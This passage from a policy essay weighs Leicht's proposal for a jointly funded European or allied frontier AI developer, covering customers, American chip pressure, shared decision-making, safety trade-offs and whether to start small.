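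Leicht also questions what a follower is for. Countries can import better models as long as American access stays open, and Leicht argues that if it closes, a follower would still leave them without the models that matter most. But this argument leaves out the case where American access closes and Chinese companies also stop publishing their weights. Hospitals and tax offices would then need a good model that someone kept improving, even if it was a year behind, and an independent follower could supply it.

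Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier because it would give companies an alternative supplier and make it harder for the leading developers to keep most of the profits from AI. Such a model could be worth funding even if it never caught up, though it would not give a cyber agency the newest tools.

### Finding customers

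A frontier developer needs buyers to pay for the next model. The think tank interface argues that Europe has too few frontier laboratories to fill the large data centres it wants to build. Leicht once dismissed model development as a "low-margin, winner-takes-all" part of the industry where a country could easily waste its money.

He replies that governments should treat the project like an aircraft carrier, which they buy for security without expecting a profit. Member governments would be its first customers, followed by companies that need a supplier Washington cannot control. Abecassis and colleagues also expect industries with sensitive work to pay for more reliable AI. European businesses have shown some interest. Eight large groups promised in December to cooperate on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, but that does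 not commit them to buying a joint model.

Leicht would also consider rules that push companies towards the project's model. This would be a mistake while the model was behind the best ones, because a German engineering firm forced to use it would suffer the disadvantage the project was meant to prevent.

### American pressure on chips

The project would have to buy its chips from American companies while openly trying to end an American advantage. Washington could block the sales, impose tariffs or reduce intelligence cooperation. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) points out that the pending Remote Access Security Act would cover rented chips too.

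Leicht proposes threatening to withhold European chip-making machines and other essential parts if Washington blocks chip sales. He also expects Nvidia to lobby for the sales, because it wants more large customers. The threat would use up leverage that could otherwise help countries get access to American models, and it could fail if one important member refused to take part.

Leicht thinks US officials may not take the project seriously until most of the chips have arrived. But the project's leaders would have to convince parliaments and top researchers that it could succeed, which would be hard to do without also convincing Washington. Relying on access to American coding agents is a similar weakness. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones, and starting with Chinese open-weight agents would be slower.

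Even with their own model, the members would therefore depend partly on the United States. A US chip ban would delay their next model, but they could keep using the one they had already built.

### Making decisions together

Member countries will argue over who gets the headquarters, data centres and jobs. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry?* argues that the EU's gigafactories are scattered because the EU cannot share the gains from putting them in one place. Distributed training makes scattered sites more useful, but a frontier laboratory still needs its best researchers to work closely together.

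Leicht would give the company's managers control over research and make governments commit most of their money at the start, with no right to take it back. This would make it harder for Washington to tempt a member away with a better deal. It would also make joining harder, because governments would have to commit billions before seeing a model. Britain might reasonably prefer even a weak American promise of access.

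### Another frontier developer and safety

A new competitor could make AI development more dangerous. It would be under pressure to catch up by testing less and releasing sooner, and spies would have another set of weights to steal. Leicht says that if it published its models and stayed four months behind the leaders, each dangerous new ability would be within reach of terrorists and hostile states four months after it first appeared.

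In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey reply that countries that only buy models have no say in how developers train and test the models. A partnership of democracies could reward honesty in its models and choose not to race for market share. They accept that the partnership would not automatically be safer. Its charter would have to let safety staff delay a release, and governments would have to respect that power even when the project was behind schedule.

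In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) instead proposed a joint project led by the United States. The project could concentrate frontier training at a few secure sites and reduce competition among allies. But another American order could still cut off the other members' access unless they received the weights and the right to keep using them.

### Whether to start small

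The Oxford memo argues that even a project that failed to reach the frontier would leave its members with better researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht replies that governments should either fund an attempt that could realistically succeed or not try at all. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises Leicht's honesty about the cost but warns that it could become an excuse for doing nothing.

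Leicht would wait to see whether the United States accepts deals that trade computing power for access. If it blocks them and allied governments are willing to pay, he would start the project. Waiting makes the project more expensive, so governments have good reason to do the cheap preparation now. RAND recommends finding spare grid capacity, checking cross-border cables and approving possible sites in advance. Other data centres could use the results even if nobody built the joint model.
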